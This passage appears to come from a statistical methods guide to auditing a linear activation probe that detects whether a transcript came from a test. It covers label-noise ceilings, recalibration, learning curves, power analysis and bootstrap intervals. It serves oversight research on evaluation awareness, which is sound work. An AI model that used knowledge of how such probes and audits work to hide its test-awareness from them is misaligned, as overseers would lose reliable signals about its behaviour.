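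AUROC depends on pairs. For two transcripts with soft labels η and η′, the probability that the first is positive and the second negative is η(1 − η′), and the probability of the reverse is η′(1 − η). The best predictor ranks the transcript with the higher soft label first, so it is wrong with the smaller of these probabilities. Dividing by the probability that a random pair contains one positive and one negative, 2θ(1 − θ), gives the highest possible AUROC:

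1 − [average over pairs of min{η(1 − η′), η′(1 − η)}] / [2θ(1 − θ)]

| Soft labels of the pair | Smaller probability |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 and 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 and 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.08 |

The average is 0.0417. With θ = 0.5, the ceiling is 1 − 0.0417 / 0.5 = 0.917. This calculation treats the four transcripts as a small sample in which no two have the same soft label. In a large test set where a quarter of the transcripts had each of the four soft labels, many pairs would be tied and the ceiling would be 0.875.

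The ceiling for wrong labels is a special case of the formula. If a judge mislabels 15% of each of two equally common classes, every soft label is 0.15 or 0.85, and the formula again gives a ceiling of 0.85.

A second version of the AUROC formula uses the larger probability in each pair. Both versions have the same expected value, but on these four transcripts the second gives 1.08, and an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Ushio and colleagues clip such estimates to the range from 0.5 to 1. They prove that the first version has the smaller variance when the classes are balanced, and give a test for choosing between the versions when the classes are imbalanced.

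In *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions*, Snoek, Jack and colleagues (2023) used an AUROC ceiling based on disagreement between people. Participants watched animated faces with random combinations of muscle movements and named the emotion they saw, if any. Published theories of which movements express which emotion predicted these answers with an average AUROC of 0.68. The average ceiling was 0.88, so the theories got 47% of the way from chance to the ceiling.

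That ceiling applies only to predictors that don't use information about the viewer. Snoek and colleagues found that part of the disagreement varied with the viewers' culture, so a predictor given information about the viewer, which an ordinary probe lacks, could in principle exceed the ceiling.

### How precise the estimates are

Ushio and colleagues prove limits on the estimation error. If the auditor knows the soft labels and θ exactly, then with 1,000 transcripts the estimated balanced error is within 0.021 of the true optimum with 95% probability. For AUROC, the limit is looser, at 0.12 with balanced classes and 0.28 if 5% of transcripts are positive. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors should be much smaller. If the auditor also has to estimate θ from the same data, the limit for AUROC with 1,000 transcripts is above 1 and therefore uninformative. A bootstrap, which recomputes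 the ceiling on many resampled versions of the test set, gives a more useful estimate of the random error.

### Recalibrating distorted soft labels

Soft labels are often systematically too confident or too cautious. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes an example from a dataset of small photographs. About 50 people labelled each photograph after it was shrunk, but the original labels were effectively based on the full-size pictures, so the people were less certain than the original labels warranted. Their votes implied a minimum error rate higher than the 0.05% that an existing image classifier had already achieved.

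The same could happen if annotators read only the end of each conversation while the probe uses activations from the whole conversation. A judge model's stated confidence may also be distorted.

The proposed fix requires one yes-or-no label per transcript that comes from the right process, such as the transcript's known origin. The auditor sorts the transcripts by their distorted soft labels, then uses isotonic regression to find the sequence of values that never decreases and is closest to the yes-or-no labels in squared error. If the labels in that order are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average. The recalibrated soft labels are 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. Six transcripts are too few, but with thousands the values settle near the true probabilities.

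In a simulation with 10,000 points and 20% positives, the recalibrated estimates of the best balanced error and AUROC were close to the true values. Estimates from the uncorrected soft labels were off by about ten times the width of the confidence intervals. Ushio and colleagues also tried recalibration on 32,829 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, using the average reviewer score as the distorted soft label and the final decision as the yes-or-no label.

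Recalibration works only if the distorted soft labels put the items in the right order, apart from random noise. In a counterexample from the 2025 paper, the two classes are perfectly separable, but every item gets a soft label of 0.5. These labels are well calibrated, since half of the items are positive, but they imply a minimum error of 0.5 when the true minimum is 0. So if annotators miss a cue that the probe can detect, the estimated ceiling will be too low and the probe may exceed it.

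It also takes a lot of data. The proven error limit shrinks with the cube root of the number of transcripts, so halving it takes eight times as many. If the soft labels are averages of a few votes, they add an error that more transcripts don't reduce, but that shrinks with the square root of the number of votes per transcript.

### Testing an estimator by adding noise

Nobody knows the true ceiling on real data, so it's hard to tell whether an estimator is accurate. Ushio and colleagues adapt a test called FeeBee, which Cedric Renggli and colleagues introduced in 2021 for estimates of the lowest possible error rate. The test adds a known amount of noise to the labels and checks whether the estimated ceiling falls as it should.

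In the simplest version, the auditor replaces a random share ν of the labels with random draws that have the same share of positives. The contamination rates of the new labels then add up to ν, so

new best AUROC − ½ = (1 − ν) × (old best AUROC − ½)

The auditor doesn't know the best possible AUROC on the original labels, but it must be between the probe's own 0.74 and 1. If the auditor replaces half of the labels, the best possible AUROC must then be between 0.62 and 0.75. If the auditor replaces 90%, it must be between 0.524 and 0.55. An estimator that always returned 0.85 would pass on the original data but fail both checks. The test's score is how far the estimates fall outside the allowed range, averaged over many noise levels.

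In the 2025 paper, isotonic regression was among the best recalibration methods on most of the six datasets. Beta calibration, which fits a particular family of curves, was often much worse. On a dataset of clothing pictures, its penalty was about 37 times that of isotonic regression.

A correct estimator must pass this test, but passing doesn't show that an estimator is correct. The test will catch an estimate that is too high by the same amount at every noise level, because the allowed range eventually becomes narrower than the error. But if an estimate started at 0.95 when the true value was 0.85 and then shrank correctly, it would stay inside the range at every noise level.

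### Too few annotators

An auditor who has no soft labels can estimate the ceiling from the share of annotators who said yes, but with few annotators the estimate is too high on average. For example, if 30% of people would call a transcript a test, the best prediction is "not a test", and a random annotator disagrees with it 30% of the time. With three annotators, the votes split two to one with probability 0.63, which gives an estimated error of ⅓. Otherwise all three agree and the estimated error is zero. The expected estimate of the error is 0.63 × ⅓ = 0.21, so the estimated accuracy ceiling for this transcript averages 0.79 instead of 0.70.

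| Annotators | Expected estimate when the true error is 0.30 | Expected estimate when the true error is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The bias always has this direction because the expected value of the smaller of two numbers can't exceed the smaller of their expected values. Ushio and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the bias shrinks in proportion to the number of annotators for clear-cut items, but only in proportion to the square root of that number for items near 50%. They showed that the bias was at most 0.003 for the photographs, which had about 50 votes each and were mostly easy.

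AUROC has the same problem, and it can be worse. In the large test set with equal numbers of transcripts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, three annotators per transcript would give an expected AUROC ceiling of 0.95 instead of 0.875. A probe that scored 0.74 against one random annotator would then seem to cover 53% of the distance from chance to the ceiling instead of 64%, and the auditor would attribute to the model a shortfall that came from the labels.

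With a fourth annotator, the auditor can also estimate the ceiling from below, by predicting the fourth person's answer from the majority of the other three. This prediction cannot beat the best predictor on average, so its accuracy tends to be lower than the ceiling. For the transcript at 30%, it would be right 61% of the time, while the vote shares give an estimate of 79%. The true ceiling is 70%. The gap between the two estimates is wide because three or four votes give little information.

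### One classifier, and answers from 0.38 to 1.03

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much the choice of estimator matters in practice. The main dataset, GoEmotions, averages only 3.4 annotators per text. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely used classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita asked what share of this error was irreducible, meaning no predictor could have avoided it.

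Having few annotators hides disagreement, which makes the irreducible error look too small. But some of the visible disagreement comes from careless mistakes rather than real ambiguity, and this makes the error look too large. Inoshita estimated how often each annotator gives a random answer and removed the disagreement this causes. Inoshita also divided each text's annotators into two groups, one for fitting the ceiling and one for scoring the classifier.

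The irreducible share was about 0.38 when Inoshita removed the estimated mistakes and used plain vote shares. It was about 0.52 with plain vote shares alone. Methods that correct for the small number of annotators gave 0.90 to 1.03. At the low end, better classifiers could eliminate most of the error, and at the high end, the classifier is already as good as any predictor can be. (A share above 1 is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a sign of an overestimated limit or leaked test data, not of superhuman performance.)

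The isotonic method doesn't solve this problem. Inoshita tried a simplified version on the yes-or-no question of whether a text expresses a given emotion. This version barely changed the vote shares and gave an irreducible error estimate of 0.027, compared with corrected estimates of 0.037 and 0.112.

The paper therefore requires any claim that a classifier has reached some percentage of what is possible to hold at the least favorable end of both the range of estimators and the 95% confidence interval, with the emotions grouped into either four or seven classes. This includes the estimator that removes mistakes and uses plain vote shares, which gives the smallest irreducible error. If the claim fails, the researcher reports only a range. The only claim about GoEmotions that passed was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. This figure is below 0.38 because Inoshita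 also varied a smoothing setting and the division of the annotators.

This rule guards against blaming the labels too much. To blame the *model* for a low score, an auditor must show that the shortfall remains even with the largest plausible irreducible error. That claim would fail on GoEmotions too, because the largest estimates leave the classifier no room to improve.

Asking the same people to label the same items again would help separate mistakes from real differences of opinion, because a person who changes their answer adds noise, while two people who keep giving opposite answers have a stable disagreement. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) separates the two by estimating how consistent each annotator is.

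### Agreement between annotators is not an upper bound

The rate at which two annotators agree can be lower than the highest accuracy a model could reach, though many researchers use it as the ceiling. Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A model that is always right would agree with each annotator 90% of the time. Researchers make the same mistake with correlations when they use the correlation between two annotators as the ceiling instead of its square root.

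Using 0.82 as the ceiling would make a probe look better than it is. An accuracy of 0.80 against one of these annotators covers 94% of the distance from 0.50 to 0.82, but only 75% of the distance to the real ceiling of 0.90. For two equally accurate annotators with independent mistakes, the ceiling is

½ [1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)]

and an agreement of 0.82 gives ½ (1 + 0.8) = 0.90.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) tested this with simulations. Two simulated annotators labelled each item "yes" with a probability that depended on one variable, and a logistic regression was trained on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the model's F1 score against the annotators averaged 0.67, while the annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. The model still scored higher in many simulations where the annotators had different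 thresholds for saying yes. It scored lower when the annotators relied heavily on a second variable that the model wasn't given.

Some real systems have also scored higher than the agreement between annotators. Richie and colleagues cite a 2017 review that found 20 such systems in six papers, including one for detecting deception. A probe can therefore score above annotator agreement without being superhuman or having been trained on leaked test data.

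Low agreement is still a reason to expect a low score, since agreement had a correlation of 0.48 with the model's score in the simulations. But agreement can also be far *above* the real ceiling if the annotators make the same mistakes, as judge models often do.

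## Measuring how far too few training examples hold a probe down

Correcting for wrong test labels raised the auditor's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.82. The corrected figure estimates how well this probe would score if every test label were correct. A probe trained on more data might score higher, because the auditor had only 4,000 transcripts to fit 4,096 weights.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the activations for positive and negative transcripts form two normally distributed clouds. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centers are a distance D apart. The simplest linear probe's weights are the average activations of the positive training examples minus those of the negative ones. With unlimited data, the weights would point exactly from the negative center to the positive one.

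With n training examples, half in each class, each class average has an error variance of 2/n per dimension, so each weight has an error variance of 4/n. For n = 4,000, the standard deviation is only 0.03, but the squared errors of all d = 4,096 weights add up to about 4d/n = 4.1. If D = 2, the squared length of the true difference is D² = 4, so noise makes up about half of the squared length of the weights, and the probe points about 45 degrees away from the right direction.

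On new transcripts, the average scores of the two classes are still about D² apart, but the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(D² + 4d/n). For two normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC depends only on the gap divided by the spread:

expected AUROC ≈ Φ(D² / [√2 × √(D² + 4d/n)])

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses D = 2 and d = 4,096.

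| Training examples | AUROC on the training examples | AUROC on new transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 40,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal is equally strong in every row. An auditor with 400 examples could easily mistake the score of 0.66 for a sign that the model represents the concept weakly. *Excess Separability* reports the same kind of effect in simulations where the true separation between the classes stayed the same but a probe's accuracy fell from 0.652 with 96 dimensions to 0.570 with 1,200. A floor measured with fewer dimensions or a different number of examples is therefore not comparable with the probe's score.

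Estimating D directly from the training data gives too high a value, because noise makes the centers look further apart. Hai and Li simulated 300 examples in 768 dimensions with no difference between the classes, and the naive estimate of the separation was 3.24. (The noise term alone would give √(4 × 768/300) = 3.2.) A real separation of that size would give an AUROC of 0.99. They avoided most of this bias by estimating the difference between the centers on two separate halves of the data and multiplying the two estimates, so the errors cancel on average. This reduced the estimate to 0.50.

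For the auditor, an AUROC of 0.82 with 4,000 examples corresponds to D = 1.89 and a limit of about 0.91 with unlimited data.

### When the training labels are wrong too

The judge model also labelled the auditor's training set. If a share a of the labelled positives are truly negative, their average shifts towards the negative center, and the reverse happens to the labelled negatives. The difference between the averages shrinks to (1 − a − b) times the true difference, while the noise stays about the same. In the formula, this has the same effect as reducing n to

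(1 − a − b)² × n

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, the auditor's 4,000 labels are equivalent to 0.75² × 4,000 = 2,250 correct ones. An AUROC of 0.82 then implies a limit of about 0.93 instead of 0.91. Either correcting all the training labels or collecting about 3,100 more transcripts with equally noisy labels would raise the probe's AUROC to about 0.86.

Wrong labels therefore do less lasting damage in the training set than in the test set, because with enough data the probe still finds the right direction. The exception is when the judge's mistakes correlate with a cue, such as a multiple-choice format. The probe then learns the cue too, and more data labelled by the same judge won't remove that error.

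### Real activations are not spherical

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and many dimensions are correlated, so a probe may need far fewer examples than the formula suggests. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* reports results for a probe that detects high-stakes situations, trained on conversations written by a Llama model. Its average AUROC was 0.82 with 10 examples, 0.90 with 30, 0.925 with 80 and 0.95 with 590. With d = 4,096 and a limit of 0.95, the formula predicts only 0.54 for 10 examples. It roughly fits the first three scores if d is about 30.

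If the auditor's concept behaved like that one, 4,000 examples would be plenty, and the probe would already be at its limit of 0.82. The auditor therefore can't use the formula to determine whether the shortage of data lowers the score by about 0.1 or not at all. The auditor can't rely on someone else's learning curve either, and has to measure the curve for this concept on this model. The curve that Wu and Wei fitted for their largest model would put the auditor's limit at 0.84, and the one for their model with half a billion parameters would put it at an impossible 1.48.

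### Fitting and testing a learning curve

The auditor trains probes on random subsets of, say, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 transcripts and scores them on the same test set. Each size below the full 4,000 needs several random subsets, because small training sets give erratic results. The coverage study used eight per size, which still left a standard error of 0.005 to 0.01 on the gain from one size to the next. The auditor should also choose the layer and the weight penalty separately for each subset. Otherwise the small subsets benefit from choices made with the full dataset.

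The next step is to fit a curve that levels off. A common choice is a power law with an offset,

AUROC = c − k × n^(−g)

where c is the score with unlimited data. According to the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), studies often find that this form fits well, although some problems with binary features gave exponential curves instead. Scores near chance can distort the fit, so *Learning Curves for Drug Response Prediction in Cancer Cell Lines* (2020) took the median score at each size and weighted it in proportion to the number of training examples.

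*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) gives a shortcut that needs only two training-set sizes. If the gap between a probe's score and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n training examples, then using four times as many examples halves the gap, so the remaining gap equals the gain from the last quadrupling. In the spherical example, the probe scores 0.715 with 1,000 examples and 0.820 with 4,000. Adding the gain of 0.105 to 0.820 gives an estimated limit of 0.925, compared with the actual limit of 0.910.

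The auditor tests the fit by leaving out the largest training size and predicting its score from the others, because a curve can pass close to all the measured points and still extrapolate badly. In *Logistic regression models for patient-level prediction based on massive observational data* (2020), a power law fitted the measured points with a median error below 0.001, but the study left open whether the power law could predict scores at larger sizes.

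A fitted curve can pass this test and still give the wrong limit. In the same spherical example, the scores at 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples are 0.620, 0.663, 0.715 and 0.770. The gains get larger with each doubling because the curve is still in its early, steepening part. An unconstrained power law fitted to these four points predicts about 0.83 for 4,000 examples, close to the true 0.82, but it never levels off and eventually passes 1.

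For the mean-difference probe there is a better option. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) equals the label-corrected AUROC. Rearranging the formula gives

1/z² = 2/D² + 8d/(D⁴ × n)

so a plot of 1/z² against 1/n is a straight line, and extending it to 1/n = 0 gives the limit. (The line stays straight if the activations vary more in some directions than in others, as long as both classes are normal and vary in the same way. The limit is then the best a mean-difference probe can do, which may be less than the best linear probe.) In the example, 1/z² falls from 1.83 at 2,000 examples to 1.19 at 4,000. Another fall of 0.64 leads to 0.55, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.91.

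Even with the right curve, small errors in the scores can change the estimated limit a lot. If the score at 4,000 examples were 0.81 or 0.83 instead of 0.82, the estimated limit would be 0.87 or 0.95. The coverage study had similar trouble with curves that were still rising at 590 examples, because a high limit approached slowly fits about as well as a lower limit approached quickly. It's therefore reasonable to trust an extrapolation only about as far as the auditor has tested it. If a curve fitted to sizes up to 1,000 correctly predicts the score at 4,000, that is decent evidence that extrapolating to 16,000 will also work. The estimated limit with unlimited data still depends on the choice of curve, so the auditor should report it with the range that other well-fitting curves give.

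A curve that has leveled off shows the limit only for that source of training data. The high-stakes probes leveled off at 0.93 to 0.95 with synthetic conversations, but the same kind of probe averaged 0.98 when trained on examples from the test distributions. More data can also lower the score. One probe of instruction following was trained on conversations that a Llama model wrote without a description of the test data, and its AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

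### The detectability threshold

If the probe scores near 0.5 at every size, there is no curve to fit, and the auditor needs to know how strong a signal the audit could have missed. Hai and Li treat this as a power analysis. For a test set with equally common classes, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3 × test-set size). To keep false alarms at 5% and still detect a signal 80% of the time, the true AUROC has to be about 2.49 standard deviations above 0.5 (1.645 for the false alarms plus 0.842 for the detection rate). With the auditor's 1,000 test transcripts, that means 0.545. Detecting an AUROC of 0.52 would take about 5,200. (The 80% target is conventional. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) uses it to judge whether a dataset is large enough to tell two probes apart.)

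In their experiments, only a share α of the sentences contained a demographic word, and the rest had random labels. For weak signals, the smallest detectable share is

α* ≈ 2.05 × 2.49 / (s × √test-set size)

where s is the separation between the two groups of sentences that do contain such a word. With s = 1 and 1,000 test sentences, α* is about 16%. Very large separations barely help, because the other sentences still carry no information. With 300 test sentences, at least 5% to 6% must contain a demographic word for even a 50% chance of detection.

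The theory was tested on six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, and four attributes: gender, race, religion and age. For each combination of model and attribute, s was measured once, on sentences that all contained a demographic word, and used to predict the best possible AUROC at nine values of α. The probes' actual scores differed from these predictions by a median of 0.015 and at most 0.048. On synthetic data with a known separation, quadrupling the test set halved the smallest detectable share, as predicted. But for trained probes, the smallest detectable share was 2 to 2.5 times the value given by the formula.

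Hai and Li correctly conclude that a null result below the threshold means the audit was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. But an audit above the threshold can still be underpowered, because the threshold assumes the best possible probe and counts only test examples. The spherical example with 4,096 dimensions shows how much the number of training examples can matter. Each row gives the weakest concept that the auditor would detect 80% of the time with 1,000 correctly labelled test transcripts.

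| Probe | Separation D | AUROC with unlimited training data |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible probe | 0.16 | 0.545 |
| Trained on 4,000 examples | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Trained on 400 examples | 1.02 | 0.77 |

With 400 training examples, the auditor would often miss a concept that a well-trained probe could detect with an AUROC of 0.75, even though the test set is large enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.545 from chance.

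Cross-validation also changes the calculation, because probes trained on overlapping data make correlated errors. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that treating five repeats of cross-validation as independent produced false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. Multiplying the standard deviation for a single test set by 1.4 fixed this but required about twice as many examples.

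### Planting a signal of known strength

An auditor can measure how sensitive the actual probe is by adding an artificial concept to real activations. The auditor shuffles the labels to break any real connection with the activations, picks a random direction, and shifts the activations of every "positive" transcript along it by a fixed number of standard deviations. They then run the complete procedure, including the choice of layer, and record whether the probe detects the signal. Repeating this with many directions and strengths gives the weakest signal that the procedure finds 80% of the time.

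Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, looked for an internal difference between knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks. To check the sensitivity of their method, they split the tasks into two arbitrary groups and planted a difference between them along ten random directions at one layer of the model OLMo 3 7B. They detected none of the ten when the difference was 0.5 to 2 standard deviations, and five when it was 4. For normal distributions, a readout along the planted direction would have an AUROC of 0.92 at 2 standard deviations and 0.998 at 4. When they also had to select the layer, they detected none even at 4 and never selected the layer with the planted difference. They selected layers by the distance between the group averages relative to the total variance, which a shift along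 one direction among thousands probably barely changes.

Their test held out whole tasks so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing individual tasks, but this left only 16 independent units. The auditor would have similarly few if the 4,000 transcripts came from a dozen benchmarks.

A low rate of false alarms doesn't show that a test is sensitive. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026), one way of comparing probes raised no false alarms on data without a signal, but it also missed a small planted signal in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. A different test found the same signal in about half of the attempts and raised at most one false alarm in 20. Passing a check with a strong, known effect isn't enough to show sensitivity either. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a physiological experiment that passed such checks but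 found no effect. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

It's better to plant signals in real activations than in simulated ones. The method in *Excess Separability* worked well in simulations, but on real models its correction for surface differences varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the random variation it was tested against.

The result also applies only to signals like the planted one. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that its test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as what it observed in its real measurements, and it draws no conclusion about weaker signals. A real concept may also be spread over several directions or appear in only some of the positive examples. The auditor can imitate the second case by shifting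 only a fraction of the positive examples.

### Getting more out of the same examples

The data ceiling depends on the kind of probe, so a better training method can raise it without new labels. One method is to penalize large weights. With a very strong penalty, logistic regression points along the difference between the class averages, which is the best direction when the classes form spherical clouds. In real activations, some directions are much noisier than others, and a good probe gives them less weight. Finding them requires estimating how all the dimensions vary together, and that estimate is very poor when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Shrinkage discriminant analysis blends this estimate with one that assumes the clouds are spherical. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that this closed about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional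 classifier and a full-dimensional one. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights reached an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complex designs clearly beat it. Nonlinear probes usually scored lower in Hai and Li's experiments, which mostly used 300 examples. The median loss in AUROC was 0.015 for a small neural network and 0.068 for a kernel method.

Another method is to reduce the number of dimensions before training, for example by keeping the 100 directions in which the activations vary most. This step needs no labels, so the auditor can use every available transcript for it. Suppose these directions contain half of D² in the example with D = 2, and the spread along each is still 1. With 400 training examples, AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.79. But the limit falls from 0.92 to 0.84, so with 40,000 examples the reduction would lower AUROC. If the concept doesn't lie in the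 high-variance directions, the reduction lowers AUROC even with little data. For example, 100 random directions would contain only about 2% of D² and give an AUROC of 0.53 with 400 examples.

When positives are scarce, adding negatives helps only up to a point. With unequal classes, the 4/n in the formula becomes 1/(number of positives) + 1/(number of negatives), so ten positives with unlimited negatives give the same value as twenty of each. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* also tested synthetic positives, written by a language model, on spam detection. Doubling the number of positives with synthetic examples raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling it with real ones. Increasing the number 10 or 20 times with synthetic examples made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the language model's style.

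If the auditor can collect more data, the choice of transcripts may matter more than their number. In the coverage study, probes typically needed only 7 to 11 synthetic examples of one kind of conversation to get half of the possible gain on that kind, whether the concept was high stakes, harm or instruction following. But with mixed training sets, they typically needed 22 examples for high stakes and 164 for instruction following. Training on one high-stakes situation helped the probe with others, but training on one way of ignoring an instruction helped much less with the rest. The auditor can check how well training carries over by training the probe on tests from one benchmark and scoring it on tests from another. If the score drops sharply, the 4,000 transcripts should cover more benchmarks, even if that means fewer from each.

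## Combining the corrections and reporting an interval

The auditor's corrected AUROC of 0.82 and the possible limit of 0.91 with far more training data both rest on estimates that could be wrong. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the claim, the meaning of the labels and the scoring rule before looking at any scores. The auditor's claim is that the activations contain information about whether a transcript came from a test, and the score is AUROC. Deciding this afterwards would let the auditor pick whichever ceiling gave the nicer result.
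2. Audit the labels. People recheck 200 random test transcripts from each labelled group, without seeing the judge model's label or the probe's score.
3. Choose the layer, token position and weight penalty using only the training data, since choosing them on the test set inflates the score. After choosing a layer, Goel and colleagues refitted the probe there on all their samples. An auditor who does this needs separate transcripts for the final score.
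4. Estimate the noise ceiling on the test set. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.15, it is 0.875.
5. Correct the score for wrong test labels, which gives 0.82.
6. Estimate the data ceiling from a learning curve, correcting every point on the curve for wrong test labels.
7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on many resampled test sets to get an interval, then vary the assumptions that resampling can't test.
8. Report the raw score, the ceilings and the corrected score together.

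### How good the audit has to be

A small audit leaves the corrected score very uncertain. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), which examines safety benchmarks for models that read images, had people check only 20 items. If the auditor had rechecked 20 transcripts per group instead of 200, a + b could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. That would put the corrected score anywhere from 0.75 to 0.94, before counting the sampling error in the measured score of 0.74.

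Checking more labels where mistakes are likely makes an audit more efficient. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, has two sources of labels. Its labels were 99.3% accurate on clips where the sources agreed and 93.5% accurate where they disagreed. Weighting the two groups by size gave an accuracy ceiling of 97.1%. The auditor could similarly run a second judge model and recheck more of the transcripts on which the two judges disagree, as long as the estimates of a and b weight each group by its true share.

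Auditors also make mistakes. One listener scored the 197 audited clips in TamilEOT, and three of those labels were wrong. If auditors made random mistakes 3% of the time, they would count some of their own errors as the judge's and estimate a + b as 0.295 instead of 0.25, which would raise the corrected score from 0.82 to 0.84.

### The interval for the running example

With 500 transcripts of each label, an AUROC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.016, so the interval from sampling error alone is about 0.71 to 0.77. Dividing the score's distance above chance by 0.75 also divides its standard error by 0.75, so the interval for the corrected score is 0.78 to 0.86, assuming a and b are known exactly. Including the sampling error from the 400 rechecked transcripts widens it to 0.77 to 0.87.

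Resampling can't detect systematic mistakes by the recheckers, so the auditor should also try values of a + b outside the range of about 0.19 to 0.31 that sampling error allows. If a + b is between 0.15 and 0.35, the corrected score is between about 0.75 and 0.92. The low end combines the lowest plausible raw score with the cleanest labels (a + b = 0.15), and the high end combines the highest plausible raw score with the noisiest labels (a + b = 0.35).

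It's better to report this wider range next to the 95% interval than to merge the two, because more transcripts would shrink only the sampling error. Inoshita also keeps sampling intervals separate from the range across estimators, and requires a claim to hold at the least favorable end. By that rule, the auditor could claim that the probe would score at least 0.75 against correct labels, but not at least 0.80.

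All of these ranges assume that the judge's mistakes depend only on the true class. In the earlier example, the probe that copied the judge's mistakes had a true AUROC of 0.68, below every range. The correction covers only the average effect of random label errors, and *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) shows that the worst-case effect is much larger, however good the classifier is.

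How much the worst case matters depends on the dataset. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (2026) counted how many labels would have to change, in the most damaging places, to erase a gap between two AUROCs. Four changes were enough on one set of 520 prompts, while another set of 1,319 required 162.

A simpler check is to score the same predictions against each annotator's labels separately. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (2026), the AUROC was 0.658 with the final labels and between 0.649 and 0.668 with each of three annotators' labels. This suggests that differences between the annotators had little effect on the score, but the check can't detect mistakes that all three made.

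### Resampling by source

Test sets often contain near-duplicates. Suppose the auditor's 1,000 test transcripts are ten rewordings each of 100 scenarios. If the probe ranks one rewording badly, it will probably rank the others badly too. With a correlation of 0.2 between transcripts from the same scenario, the variance of the score is roughly 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent transcripts. The interval around 0.74 then widens to 0.69–0.79. Even unlimited rewordings of these scenarios would give only about as much precision as 500 independent transcripts.

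*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error of an average score that accounts for such groups. For a corrected AUROC, it's easier to use a bootstrap that resamples whole sources, like the one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). The auditor draws 100 scenarios at random with replacement and takes every transcript from each, along with any rechecked labels. If a scenario is drawn twice, all of its transcripts count twice. The auditor then recomputes the raw AUROC, a, b and the corrected score, and repeats the whole process 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected scores form the 95% interval. The probe stays fixed because the question is how well this probe would score.

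*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* resampled medical facts in this way, keeping the right and wrong answers about each fact together. Its test set had 200 statements about 100 facts, and the interval for its best probe ran from 0.74 to 0.86. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models' research proposals. Resampling its 200 shared contexts instead of its 1,200 individual comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the most common ranking of the models didn't change in any of the 10,000 resamples.

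The auditor also has to decide what counts as a source. If scenarios from the same benchmark resemble one another, the benchmark is the safer unit, but a dozen benchmarks are too few for a reliable bootstrap. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had this problem with 20 source items. For one effect, the p-value was 0.025 with a standard test and 0.18 with the bootstrap, even though the effect had the same direction in 99.5% of the resamples. A few resamples contained almost no variation in the outcome and produced very unstable standard errors.

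*MisleadQA* (2026) requires at least 20 distinct sources per model and repeats its analysis with larger groups as a check. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) also reports estimates that balance the sources, to see whether the result depends mainly on sources with many test items.

### Why the ceiling belongs inside each resample

If every resample uses the same ceiling estimate, the interval leaves out the error in that estimate. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) holds several estimated inputs fixed in its bootstrap and notes that a full bootstrap would only widen the intervals.

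Holding the ceiling fixed can also make the interval for a corrected probe score too wide, because the score and the ceiling vary together. Suppose the judge makes most of its mistakes on a few scenarios. A resample that includes those scenarios more often might have a + b = 0.30 and an expected raw AUROC of 0.724. Correcting that score with the original a + b of 0.25 gives 0.80, which makes the extra label noise look like a change in the probe. Using the resample's own a + b gives 0.82 again.

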